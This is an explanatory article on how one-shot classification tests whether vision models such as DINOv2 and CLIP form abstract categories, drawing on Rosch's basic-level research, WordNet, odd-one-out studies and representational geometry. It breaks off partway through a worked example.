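# One-shot classification of abstract categories in vision models

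## One-shot classification and levels of abstraction

One-shot classification is a test for computer vision models, programs that learn from large collections of images to tell what a picture shows. The experimenter gives the model one labelled image of each of several categories and has it sort new images into them. With a narrow category such as sock, this tests recognition, because the labelled image and the new images that belong with it all show socks. With a broad category, the model may have to group objects that look different. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, give the example of a clothing category whose only labelled image shows a helmet. The model should also put a sock in this category, even though a sock differs from a helmet in shape, material and where it is worn.

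Some researchers judge whether a model has acquired an abstract category, meaning a broad category that groups several concrete ones, by whether it can apply a label from one kind of object to another. How well the scores measure this depends on what the model has to do in a trial and on what makes clothing a broader category than sock.

### How a trial works

In an N-way K-shot trial, the model chooses among N categories after receiving K labelled images of each, so a five-way one-shot trial uses five labelled images in all. "Few-shot" covers any small K, usually no more than five or ten. A model that guesses at random gets 1/N of the answers right on average, which is 20% with five categories and 50% with two. K counts only the labelled images in the trial. The model has usually processed millions of images beforehand, so in a one-shot test of clothing it has very likely seen socks and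 helmets already.

A trained network represents an image as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers or more. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so images with similar embeddings lie close together. The usual one-shot test leaves the network unchanged and fits a very simple classifier to its embeddings.

Nearest-prototype classification is the simpler of the two common methods. The experimenter averages the embeddings of the labelled images in each category to get a prototype, then assigns each new image to the category with the closest prototype. Closeness can be measured by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. In a one-shot trial, each category has only one labelled image, so the prototype is that image's embedding.

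A linear readout instead learns a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ for each category k. It turns an embedding z into a probability for each category by the formula

p(k | z) = exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ)

and picks the category with the highest one. Statisticians call this multinomial logistic regression. With so few labelled images, countless settings of the weights fit them perfectly, so researchers normally add a penalty on large weights, which settles the choice.

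In this example of a two-way one-shot trial, the categories are clothing and vehicle, and the network represents each image by only two numbers. The labelled images are a helmet at (1, 5) and a truck at (5, 1). All the values are invented.

| Image to sort | Embedding | Distance to helmet | Distance to truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another helmet | (2, 5) | 1.0 | 5.0 | clothing |
| Shirt | (2, 3) | 2.2 | 3.6 | clothing |
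| Bus | (5, 2) | 5.0 | 1.0 | vehicle |
| Sock | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 2.2 | vehicle (wrong) |

The model scores 75%, classifying the second helmet, the shirt and the bus correctly and the sock incorrectly. Only the helmet was the same kind of object as one of the model's examples. The shirt and the bus were classified correctly because they happen to lie on the correct side of the decision boundary.

A linear readout would give the same four answers. With one labelled image in each of two categories, the penalty removes any weight along directions in which the two images do not differ, and the boundary falls exactly halfway between them. Here the boundary is the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal, and the readout classifies an image as clothing if its second coordinate is larger than its first.

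If the experimenter instead draws the sock as the labelled example of clothing and leaves both helmets to be sorted, all four answers are correct on the same embeddings. Because the result can change with the examples drawn even when the network stays the same, experimenters repeat a trial many times with new random examples and report the average.

The choice of readout can also matter when there are more categories and more images. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained a network on ten broad labels, such as mammal and vehicle, and tested how well its embeddings separated the thirty narrower categories within them. A linear readout classified 80% of the test images correctly, compared with 66% for nearest-prototype classification. Both methods used a full set of training images, so these were not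 one-shot trials, but the fourteen-point gap came from the same embeddings, which shows that a score depends on the readout as well as the network.

### Subordinate, basic and superordinate categories

Psychologists had defined "broad" and "narrow" categories more precisely long before anyone tested neural networks this way. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) started from taxonomies in which each category lies wholly inside the one above it, and they called a category more abstract the more it includes. They claimed that one level, the basic level, is special. Chair, car and socks are basic-level categories. Superordinate categories (furniture, vehicle, clothing) are above them, and subordinate categories (kitchen chair, sports car, knee socks) are below.

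Rosch and colleagues argued that this happens because features of real things tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. An attribute is a good cue to a category if most things that have it belong to the category, and they added up the value of all such cues to get the category's cue validity. Superordinate categories have low cue validity because their members have little in common. Subordinate categories also have low cue validity, because a kitchen chair, for instance, shares nearly all its attributes with other chairs. Cue validity is highest at the basic level.

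To test this, they gave 200 students the names of objects from nine taxonomies and asked them to list each object's attributes. Twenty students received each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the corrected counts for four of the taxonomies, averaged where a level had several names.

| Taxonomy | Superordinate name | Basic-level names | Subordinate names |
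|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

The jump between the first two columns is the main result for clothing, furniture and vehicles. Across clothing, furniture, vehicles, tools, fruit and musical instruments, the students' lists had a total of ten common attributes for the superordinate names, and seven of those were very general functions, which a photograph shows only indirectly. The movements people make with objects followed the same pattern. Students described about 19 movements in common for particular garments and 2 for clothing.

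Rosch and colleagues ran two further experiments on appearance alone. In the first, they traced the outlines of photographed objects, scaled them to the same size, laid one over another and compared the area the two shared with the area they did not. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic category overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category. In the second, they averaged pairs of outlines and asked people to identify the results. When both objects came from one basic category, people picked the right superordinate category for 27 of 32 drawings. They did much worse when the objects came from two basic categories, such as a shirt and a shoe, and when they could recognise neither object, they named the superordinate category no better than chance. These results suggest that a model could not use shape to generalise from a helmet to a sock, but they fall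 well short of proving that clothing has no common look, because outlines leave out colour, texture and setting.

People were also quickest at the basic level. When they saw a picture just after hearing a name, they took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm a correct basic name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate name. Rosch and colleagues speculated that a viewer first recognises the basic category and then infers the superordinate one from it. If so, a person looking at a picture of a sock first recognises it as a sock, then infers that it is clothing from knowledge about socks that is not in the picture.

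Small children also found superordinate categories harder. They were shown three photographs and told to put together the two that were "the same kind of thing". Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the matching pair came from one basic category, such as two cats shown with a car. When the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog, they were right 55% of the time, where chance was one in three. Four-year-olds were right on 96% of these superordinate pairs. Children sorted the photographs correctly more often than they named them correctly, so they were not simply matching words.

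Rosch and colleagues had expected sparrow and eagle to be basic categories and bird to be superordinate, but for their students bird, fish and tree behaved as basic categories, like chair and car. The researchers attributed this partly to what city-dwelling students know, and they described one participant, a former airplane mechanic, who had far more to say about kinds of airplane than anyone else. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later confirmed the effect of expertise, finding that experts name and recognise things in their own field as readily at the subordinate level as at the basic one. The levels therefore depend on both the categories and the people who use them.

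### WordNet and its levels

Vision researchers mostly take their levels of abstraction from existing sources such as WordNet, a database of English whose nouns form a hierarchy from specific to general. According to *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2019), WordNet contains 155,000 words in 117,000 sets of synonyms, with links between the sets such as "a granny smith is an apple" and "an apple is a fruit". ImageNet, the image collection on which the field trained and compared models through most of the 2010s, takes its category labels from WordNet. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that ImageNet's makers organised it this way because they assumed the hierarchy would help people build efficient classifiers. Anyone who wants a broad category can move up from a specific label such as "sock" or "swan" to a more general one and collect every image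 beneath it, with no new labelling.

The steps up the WordNet hierarchy do not match the psychological levels. From dalmatian, WordNet goes up to dog, then through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal, while most speakers would go from dog to animal in one step. *Automatic Identification of Basic-Level Categories* (Mills, Bond and Levow, 2018) points out that WordNet also does not mark which entries are basic. An entry's depth is not enough to identify it as basic, because the basic level sits at different depths in different branches. The paper's system combined depth with clues such as word endings and the number of entries below, and reached 77% accuracy on categories from psychological experiments. Some chains contain no basic category, according to Mills's *Labeling and Automatically Identifying Basic-Level Categories*.

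The two schemes sometimes group things differently. Psychologists have used "exercise equipment" as a superordinate category, but Mills and colleagues found its members in separate parts of WordNet, under sports equipment, exercise device and athletic facility.

Chen and colleagues use both bird and clothing as abstract categories, and Ahn and colleagues count bird as superordinate, along with vehicle and fruit. By the measures of Rosch and colleagues, however, bird is a basic category whose members share fourteen attributes, while clothing is a superordinate category whose members share only two. Treating bird as superordinate is still reasonable in WordNet, where it has many kinds beneath it. In a one-shot test, a model can use feathers, wings and a beak to match an owl with a swan, but it has far fewer shared features for matching a sock with a helmet. An average score over both categories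 hides this difference.

### The models

Four kinds of model recur in this research, and they differ mainly in what they learned from. A supervised classifier learns to predict the labels people have given to images, typically from the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet set. Most of those categories are subordinate, as Ahn and colleagues note, and 120 of them are dog breeds. After training, researchers discard the final layer, which outputs the labels, and use the layer before it as the embedding. Such a network has been trained on thousands of labelled socks and helmets, but normally without a label that covers both.

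SimCLR, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, uses no labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give them similar embeddings while pushing the embeddings of other images away. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, also learns from images alone. It trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same image. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. Its training pulls the embedding of each image towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. Of these models, only CLIP learned from sentences about its images. In one-shot tests, researchers normally use only CLIP's image network, so it works from image embeddings as the others do.

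### Benchmarks with one level of category

One-shot learning benchmarks began with narrow categories, which is why tests of broader ones, such as a category that includes both socks and helmets, are comparatively rare. In *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2006), Li Fei-Fei, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona showed that a statistical model could learn a new category from one to five images by reusing what it had learned about a few earlier categories. At the time, learning a category generally took hundreds or thousands of images. They tested the model on 101 kinds of object, each time asking it to distinguish images that contained the object from images that did not.

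In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum focused on how programs compare with people at one-shot classification. Their dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by twenty people. In the one-shot test, a person or program received one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among twenty from that alphabet, drawn by someone else. Lake and his colleagues' program, which modelled characters as sequences of pen strokes, had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. The test covered only individual characters, although the alphabets could have served as broader categories.

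In 2016 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved the problem to photographs with *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They trained their network on many small practice trials in the same format as the test. For this, they assembled miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet categories with 600 pictures each. They trained the network on some of these categories and tested it only on the rest. Later work tried to improve on their five-way one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet.

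miniImageNet mixes what psychologists call subordinate categories, such as golden retriever, with basic-level ones, such as lion. Within a trial, however, only one level matters, because every image to be classified comes from the same narrow category as one of the labelled images. A golden retriever can always be matched with another golden retriever. A model can therefore do well by recognising kinds of object it has not seen in training, and its score does not depend on whether its embeddings place retrievers near other dogs.

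Two later benchmarks do use the WordNet hierarchy, but for another purpose. Mengye Ren, Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues built tieredImageNet in 2018 because the training and test categories of miniImageNet were too similar. In a common version of the older benchmark, pipe organ was a training category and electric guitar a test category, so a network could benefit from having learned about musical instruments. They therefore sorted 608 ImageNet categories into 34 broader groups and assigned whole groups to training, validation or testing. The groups serve to separate training and test categories, and no trial has a broad category such as "musical instrument" as an answer.

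Meta-Dataset (Triantafillou et al., 2020) combines ten image collections, including Omniglot and ImageNet. Each ImageNet trial draws its categories from below one point in ImageNet's category hierarchy. If that point is "dog", the model has to tell breeds apart, while a higher point gives a mixture of categories that are easier to distinguish. The hierarchy therefore controls how hard a trial is, but the correct answer is still a narrow category at the bottom.

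The same materials could be used to test abstract categories with one change to the labels. The experimenter would label the pipe organ "musical instrument" and count the model's answer as correct if it gave the electric guitar the same label.

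## The view that models recognise objects but do not organise them into broader categories

Chen and colleagues tested how well DINOv2 networks could sort a set of ImageNet photographs after one example of each category. The networks sorted between 75% and 86% of the photographs correctly when the categories were narrow, such as sock and swan, but only a little over half when there were eight broad categories, such as clothing and bird. Chen and colleagues concluded that such models can recognise objects but have not learned how kinds of object are related. For example, a network may place all photographs of socks close together and all photographs of helmets close together, but place the socks no nearer to the helmets than to the canoes.

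Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind and in Berlin, used a different method to reach a similar conclusion in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They asked people which of three photographs was least like the other two, and checked whether the models' embeddings implied the same choice. In the revised study, published in *Nature* a year later, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that models capture the similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but represent the relation between dogs and fish much less systematically. Lead author Lukas Muttenthaler says in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* that the study examined what machine learning systems lack in "how they organize and form representations".

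### Fifty categories and their groupings

The 50 categories in the one-shot test are an odd assortment because they come from an earlier brain-imaging study, in which three people looked at photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. Chen and colleagues used 150 of these categories to retrain models on the brain recordings and kept the other 50 for testing. For those 50, they took 66,067 photographs from ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 categories, with between 275 and 2,115 photographs per category.

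In the concrete version of the test, each of the 50 categories is a separate answer. For the abstract versions, Chen and colleagues moved up the WordNet hierarchy and chose sets of two to nine broader categories. The set of two consists of living thing and non-living thing. The set of four consists of bird, invertebrate, mammal and artifact, so it leaves out the goldfish and the iguana. Some sets contain categories that few people would name, such as instrumentality, WordNet's term for things made to serve a purpose. The main comparison uses a set of eight, which covers 29 of the 50 concrete categories.

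| Abstract category | Concrete categories in it |
|---|---|
| Arthropod | crab, housefly, butterfly |
| Bird | swan, owl, duck |
| Ungulate | domestic llama, camel, goat |
| Home appliance | washer, microwave |
| Equipment | iPod, bowling ball, videocassette recorder |
| Musical instrument | mandolin, grand piano, tambourine, electric guitar, harp |
| Vehicle | bulldozer, barrow, airliner, covered wagon, canoe, snowmobile |
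| Clothing | cowboy hat, dress hat, football helmet, sock |

In each trial, Chen and colleagues drew one photograph at random from each of the eight groups, fitted a linear readout to the eight embeddings and used it to sort the remaining photographs. They averaged the scores over 100 trials.

A draw might produce a crab, a swan, a goat, a microwave, a bowling ball, a harp, a canoe and a football helmet. Recognising objects is enough to sort other swans and canoes, but not an owl, an airliner or a sock, because the readout has no examples of them. Chen and colleagues consider the task a test of concepts for this reason.

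They tested SimCLR and DINOv2 in three sizes and CLIP in two. All were untreated, meaning not trained further on human judgments or brain recordings. The table gives the scores of the smallest and largest DINOv2 networks. Size here is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| | 50 concrete categories | 8 abstract categories |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 22 million parameters | 74.94% | 54.37% |
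| DINOv2, 304 million parameters | 85.87% | 52.82% |
| Guessing | 2% | 12.5% |

The abstract scores are 21 and 33 points below the concrete ones, even though the abstract task has fewer possible answers and so should be easier to guess. The larger network made over 40% fewer errors than the smaller one on the concrete categories, but slightly more on the abstract categories.

The fall from 54.37% to 52.82% is small, but a statistical test across the 100 trials suggests that it is unlikely to be due to the choice of example photographs (P = 0.0007). Every trial used the same 29 kinds of object, however, so accuracy might not fall for other broad categories. The argument depends more on the absence of a gain in DINOv2, and Chen and colleagues report similar trends for SimCLR and CLIP. The larger CLIP network was clearly better than the smaller one on the concrete categories, but the two did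 not differ significantly on the abstract categories (P = 0.30).

Chen and colleagues infer from this that the two tasks draw on different abilities. If recognising a sock and grouping it with a helmet depended on the same knowledge, a network that became much better at the first should also have improved at least somewhat at the second. They describe recognition in current models as "rooted in statistical correlations rather than conceptual abstraction" and argue that more data and more parameters will mainly improve recognition. The inference is reasonable as long as a better network could score higher on the test. Whether it could depends partly on how many kinds of object have no example.

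### How far apart the categories lie

A one-shot score also reflects the readout and the luck of the draw. Chen and colleagues therefore examined the embeddings directly with the silhouette coefficient, a measure of how well a set of labels matches the way points cluster. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own category, and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other category. The image's silhouette is

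s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the coefficient for the whole set is the average over all images. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that images lie much closer to their own category than to any other, and a negative value means that they lie closer to another category than to their own.

In the invented clothing and vehicle embeddings from the first worked example, the second helmet, at (2, 5), is on average 2.05 from the other clothing and 4.62 from the two vehicles, so its silhouette is 0.56. The sock, at (3, 2), is on average 2.73 from the other clothing and 2.12 from the vehicles, so its silhouette is −0.22. The calculation uses no labelled example, so the sock's silhouette would be the same whichever images the experimenter drew.

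For the base-size CLIP network, the coefficient was 0.231 with the 50 concrete categories as labels, 0.144 with the eight abstract categories, and 0.044 with three even broader ones. Each figure is an average over 50 runs, each on a random fifth of the photographs. By this measure, the broadest categories hardly correspond to clusters.

Members of a broad category vary more than those of a narrow one, but whether this causes such a fall in silhouette depends on how the network arranges the kinds of object. Imagine two kinds of clothing and two kinds of vehicle. Photographs of the same kind are 1 unit apart, and photographs of different kinds are 10 units apart. With the four kinds as labels, every photograph has a silhouette of (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. With the two broad categories as labels, half of the other photographs in a photograph's category are 1 unit away and half are 10 units away, an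 average of 5.5, so the silhouette drops to 0.45. If all the clothing is instead 100 units from all the vehicles, and nothing else changes, the silhouette for the four kinds stays at 0.9 while the silhouette for the broad categories rises to 0.945.

A steep fall is therefore a sign that the network separates kinds of object without grouping them into broader categories, as Chen and colleagues claim. Positive values also call for caution, because the 0.45 came from an arrangement with no broad organisation. It was positive because photographs of the same kind stay close together whichever broader label they share.

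Chen and colleagues then compared the models with the brain using a dissimilarity matrix, a grid with one row and one column for each of the 50 categories. Each cell holds the distance between two categories, measured as one minus their cosine similarity. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity. Three people had each viewed one photograph from each category 24 times. Chen and colleagues took recordings from three areas of higher visual cortex, reduced them to eight summary components, computed the distances and averaged the three people's matrices.

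Fifteen of the 50 categories are living things and 35 are not. With the two groups in separate blocks of the matrix, the brain data form a visible cluster for each. Among the models, only CLIP came near this pattern, with a recognisable cluster for living things. SimCLR and DINOv2 had neither cluster, even though they distinguished the individual categories well. Chen and colleagues attribute the low abstract scores to this lack of clustering, because a network that does not represent the owl, the goat and the crab close together has no basis for recognising them all as living things from a single example.

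This is suggestive evidence about the models but weaker evidence about human concepts, because it rests on three people, 50 photographs, and clusters that the reader is meant to pick out by eye. The choice of brain areas may also have increased the contrast. One of the three areas responds most strongly to faces and another to places, so their combined activity could separate animals from buildings and machines without reflecting a general concept of living things.

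A comparison with WordNet fits the view less well. Chen and colleagues counted the steps between each pair of the 50 categories in WordNet and compared the result with the distances between the categories' average embeddings. They write that models without brain training "showed no such alignment", but they report a correlation of 0.64 for the base-size CLIP network without that training, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. CLIP's arrangement of the categories was therefore far from random with respect to the hierarchy, which rules out the strongest version of the view, at least for CLIP. This result is compatible with the low silhouettes, since categories can lie in roughly the right order without forming separate groups.

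### Human and model choices on the Levels dataset

In an odd-one-out task, a person looks at three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. To get a model's answer, researchers find the two images with the most similar embeddings and count the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time. The task does not require learning a category from an example, so the result does not depend on which image is chosen to represent clothing or birds.

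The largest collection of odd-one-out choices, THINGS, holds 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people on photographs of 1,854 objects. Its triplets combine objects at random, so they nearly always show three different kinds of thing. Chen and colleagues found that an unmodified CLIP network agreed with people on 43.74% of a sample of these triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues found agreement ranging from 34.84% for a large supervised classifier to 51.24% for DINOv2. The noise ceiling, an estimate of the best a model could do given how much people disagree, was 66.67%.

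THINGS does not separate levels of abstraction, so Muttenthaler and colleagues built a dataset called Levels that does. Its photographs come from ImageNet, and its triplets are of three types:

- A coarse triplet shows objects from three different categories.
- A fine triplet shows three photographs from one category.
- A class-boundary triplet shows two photographs from one category and one from another.

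The researchers used WordNet to merge the ImageNet categories into 717 groups, so that all the dog breeds formed one group, and then sampled the groups equally. Random sampling would have filled the set with dogs and birds, because ImageNet has so many kinds of each.

The researchers recruited 508 people online and kept the answers of 473, excluding mainly those who failed simple check questions or often ran out of time. Each person judged 330 triplets. Five people judged each triplet, and their majority answer was treated as correct. The researchers measured agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four. Agreement was 89.21% on class-boundary triplets, 65.92% on fine triplets and 61.92% on coarse ones. People also took longest on the coarse triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds compared with about two seconds for class-boundary triplets.

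The table shows how often untreated models chose the same image as the majority. The three classifiers learned from ImageNet's labels. CapPa and SigLIP are both from Google. CapPa learned by writing captions for images, and SigLIP learned to match images with text, much as CLIP did. DINOv1 is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 22 million parameters | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
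| Classifier, 87 million parameters | 36.10% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
| Classifier, 305 million parameters | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
| CapPa | 42.99% | 49.36% | 70.37% |
| SigLIP | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |
| DINOv1 | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| Agreement between people | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

In the *Nature* text, Muttenthaler and colleagues give the range on coarse triplets as 36.09% to 57.38%, though the largest classifier scored slightly below this range. That classifier is the clearest case for their view. It matched people on 94% of the triplets where recognising the objects is enough, but on coarse triplets it did barely better than guessing and worse than the smallest classifier, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2, a different kind of model, on a task without labelled examples.

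The classifiers had an advantage on class-boundary triplets, because those triplets test the distinctions that ImageNet's labels had taught them. But DINOv1 and DINOv2, which learned without labels, matched people's choices on these triplets about as often as the classifiers did. Training on narrow labels therefore does not fully explain the gap between recognition and broad similarity.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on Ecoset, which has 565 everyday categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000. On coarse triplets, three of the four scored between 2 and 10 points higher than the same network trained on ImageNet, but none reached 46%. If ImageNet's narrow labels were the only cause of the low scores, the gains should have been larger.

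The models' uncertainty on coarse triplets also bore little relation to people's. A model is uncertain when its three similarities are nearly equal, and people tend to answer slowly when they are uncertain. The rank correlations between model uncertainty and people's response times were between 0.21 and 0.43 on class-boundary triplets, but only between −0.01 and 0.18 on coarse triplets. So besides getting difficult coarse comparisons wrong, the models failed to distinguish the comparisons that people find difficult from those they find easy.

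### Recognition, local similarity and global similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues contrast local with global similarity in their conclusion, but the class-boundary results support a narrower contrast, between recognising a category and comparing different categories. It is less clear from Levels whether models have also learned local similarity, because most did badly on the fine triplets too. The largest classifier fell 25 points short of human agreement on fine triplets and 26 points short on coarse ones. DINOv2 was nearer to human agreement on the coarse triplets (4.5 points short) than on the fine ones (8.2 points short).

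This is partly because all three photographs in a fine triplet come from a single ImageNet category. They may show three dogs of the same breed, so people have to choose by pose, colour or setting. Levels does not directly test the local similarity that Muttenthaler and colleagues have in mind, such as the resemblance between two breeds, which falls between the fine and the class-boundary triplets.

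Better evidence comes from ratings that Joshua Peterson and colleagues had collected. People rated how similar two objects were on a scale from 0 to 10. In some sets, both objects came from one broad group, such as fruits or furniture, and another set was mixed. If models learn local similarity better than global similarity, their embeddings should match the ratings better within groups than in the mixed set. Muttenthaler and colleagues found this for five of seven untreated models. For the medium-sized classifier, the rank correlation was 0.234 within groups and 0.092 in the mixed set, and for DINOv1 it was 0.474 and 0.299. DINOv2 and SigLIP matched the ratings slightly better in the mixed set.

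DINOv2 provides mixed evidence for this view. In the Chen study, its dissimilarity matrix had no cluster for living things, while CLIP's did. On Levels, however, DINOv2 agreed with people on coarse triplets more often than any other untreated vision model, and much more often than SigLIP, which is closely related to CLIP. These results don't contradict each other outright, because the two studies used different measures and images. But the general claim that vision models lack broad organisation hides large differences between them, and their ranking depends on the measure.

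Disagreement among people also limits what the coarse scores can show. A randomly chosen person matched the majority of the other four only 62% of the time, and the instructions allowed people to choose by meaning or by appearance. Someone who sees a red car, a red apple and a green pear may pick the car because it is not a fruit, or the pear because it is not red. A model that picks the pear may therefore still represent fruit as a category. This ambiguity matters a good deal for DINOv2's score of 57%, but hardly at all for the two larger classifiers, whose scores near 35% show that they match neither way of choosing.

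Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's multimodal language models, which take both text and images, on Levels to find out whether the weakness extends beyond pure vision models. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with people on 55.0% of the coarse triplets and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3%. The researchers concluded that it does, because both models scored below the vision models the team had trained further on human judgments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within a percentage point of the rate at which people agreed with each other, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

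### From a disordered map to a wrong label

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a plain-language account by two of the DeepMind researchers, compares how people and vision models pick the odd one out of three images. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, because the other two are furry four-legged mammals. Most models pick the cat, which Lampinen and Greff attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture. They add that a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car may still miss what a car has in common with an airplane.

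Muttenthaler and colleagues found that an untreated classifier places the embeddings of lizards close to those of some plants and fruits, which resemble them in texture, colour or background. The classifier can still recognise a lizard, because lizards can form a tight cluster of their own wherever that cluster lies. But if a photograph of a lizard is the only labelled example of "animal", a readout that works by distance will classify some fruits as animals and may fail to classify a camel as one.

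The way networks are trained makes this view plausible. A supervised classifier's training score depends only on the probability it gives to the correct label, so confusing an iguana with a fig is penalised no more than confusing it with another lizard. SimCLR pushes the embeddings of different images apart even when they show the same kind of object. Neither method directly rewards a network for placing different kinds of animal, such as lizards and camels, near each other. If they do end up close together, it must be because their photographs have features in common, and a photograph of a lizard on a leaf may share more with one of a fruit on a branch than with one of a camel.

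Muttenthaler and colleagues contrast this with human brain activity, in which earlier studies had found organisation at several scales, from the broad division between animate and inanimate things to fine distinctions within each. They also found that untreated networks trained by different methods arranged the same images quite differently, and that supervised classifiers differed the most. This would be expected if the usual training methods determine which images belong to the same kind of object but not how those kinds are arranged relative to one another.

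Two-dimensional maps of the embeddings give the same impression. In Lampinen and Greff's map for an untreated classifier, animals, food and furniture are mixed together, with a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass side by side. Chen and colleagues made a similar map for CLIP and found that it was not organised by the eight abstract categories. However, these maps keep only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most and drop several hundred others, so categories that overlap on the map may be well separated in the full embedding.

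Both groups infer that training has taught the models which photographs show the same kind of thing, and perhaps which kinds are closely related, but not how the kinds fit into larger categories. A model with this gap will do well on one-shot tests with narrow categories. On tests with broad categories, it will fail mainly on kinds of object for which it has no example. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that models cannot capture the relations between concepts, while Muttenthaler and colleagues say that models capture the broader relations less systematically. The weaker claim fits the results better, given CLIP's correlation with WordNet and DINOv2's coarse score.

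Both groups link poor organisation to poor scores, and both also retrained models to bring their embeddings closer to human judgments or brain activity. They report better one-shot classification after retraining, which they take as a sign that the missing organisation caused the poor scores.

However, nearly all the evidence from untreated models consists of distances calculated over the whole embedding. The silhouette scores, dissimilarity matrices and odd-one-out choices all depend on these distances. The one-shot scores largely do too, because a readout fitted to one image per category cannot separate the differences that matter from those that don't. A network could encode whether something is alive in a few directions and use the rest for colour, texture, pose and background. Its lizards would then lie close to fruit even though the embedding clearly encoded them as animals.

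## The view that broad categories are already present in visual features

Some researchers think that trained networks already encode broad categories such as animal, and that a low one-shot score shows only that one image is not enough to find the category's boundary. Researchers could instead fit a readout to fifty animals and fifty objects, to look for differences between the two groups that hold across all the images.

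The view depends on the difference between separability and learnability from one example. Two categories are linearly separable if some flat boundary in the embedding space separates all the images of one category from all the images of the other. They are learnable from one example if a readout fitted to one image of each category gives a boundary that comes close to separating them.

Categories can be perfectly separable in an embedding and still be almost impossible to learn from one example of each. Suppose an embedding has 400 numbers. The first is 1 for every animal and −1 for every object, and the other 399 vary at random from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary based on the first number alone classifies every image correctly. But a labelled animal and a labelled object differ by only 2 units on that number and by about 28 units across the rest. A one-shot readout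 puts its boundary halfway between the two images, at right angles to the line joining them, so the boundary depends almost entirely on the irrelevant numbers and classifies new images little better than guessing.

### Centre, radius and dimension

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for how many errors a readout should make after a given number of examples. It applies to nearest-prototype classification with two categories, a and b, and m labelled images of each. The theory treats the embeddings of each category as a cloud, roughly a stretched ball in many dimensions, with three main properties:

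- The centre is the average embedding of the category's images.
- The radius R is the typical distance of an image from the centre (the square root of the average squared distance).
- The dimension D is the effective number of directions in which the images vary. If Rᵢ is the spread in direction i, then D = (ΣRᵢ²)² / ΣRᵢ⁴. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has a dimension of 10, and one that spreads almost entirely in a single direction has a dimension close to 1.

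For new images of category a, the theory gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNRₐ = ½ · [S + (R_b²/Rₐ² − 1)/m] / √(1/(Dₐm) + V_b/m + Vₐ)

The predicted error is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds this ratio. Ratios of 0, 1 and 2 give predicted errors of 50%, 16% and 2.3%.

The signal S is the squared distance between the two centres divided by Rₐ². It is large when the categories are far apart relative to their size.

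The second term in the top line is a bias that appears when the clouds differ in size. It is negative for the larger cloud, so images from the more varied category are misclassified more often. The bias is divided by m, so it shrinks as the number of labelled images grows.

The term 1/(Dₐm) under the square root is the noise from comparing a new image with labelled images that are themselves off-centre. A high dimension reduces this noise because there are many possible directions, and two images are rarely off-centre in the same one.

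V_b and Vₐ measure how far the two clouds spread along the line joining their centres. V_b is divided by m because it reflects chance variation in the labelled images of b, while Vₐ is left undivided because a new image can lie towards the wrong category however accurately the readout estimates the centres.

### Two compact categories and two spread-out ones

This example uses invented values. Two compact categories (sock and swan) each have a radius of 10, and two spread-out ones (clothing and vehicle) each have a radius of 20. In both pairs, the centres are 10 units apart and each cloud has a dimension of 25. For each cloud, 1% of the squared spread lies along the line between the centres, so Vₐ and V_b are both 0.01 × S.

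For clothing and vehicle, S is 10²/20² = 0.25. The clouds are the same size, so there is no bias. With one labelled image of each, the ratio is

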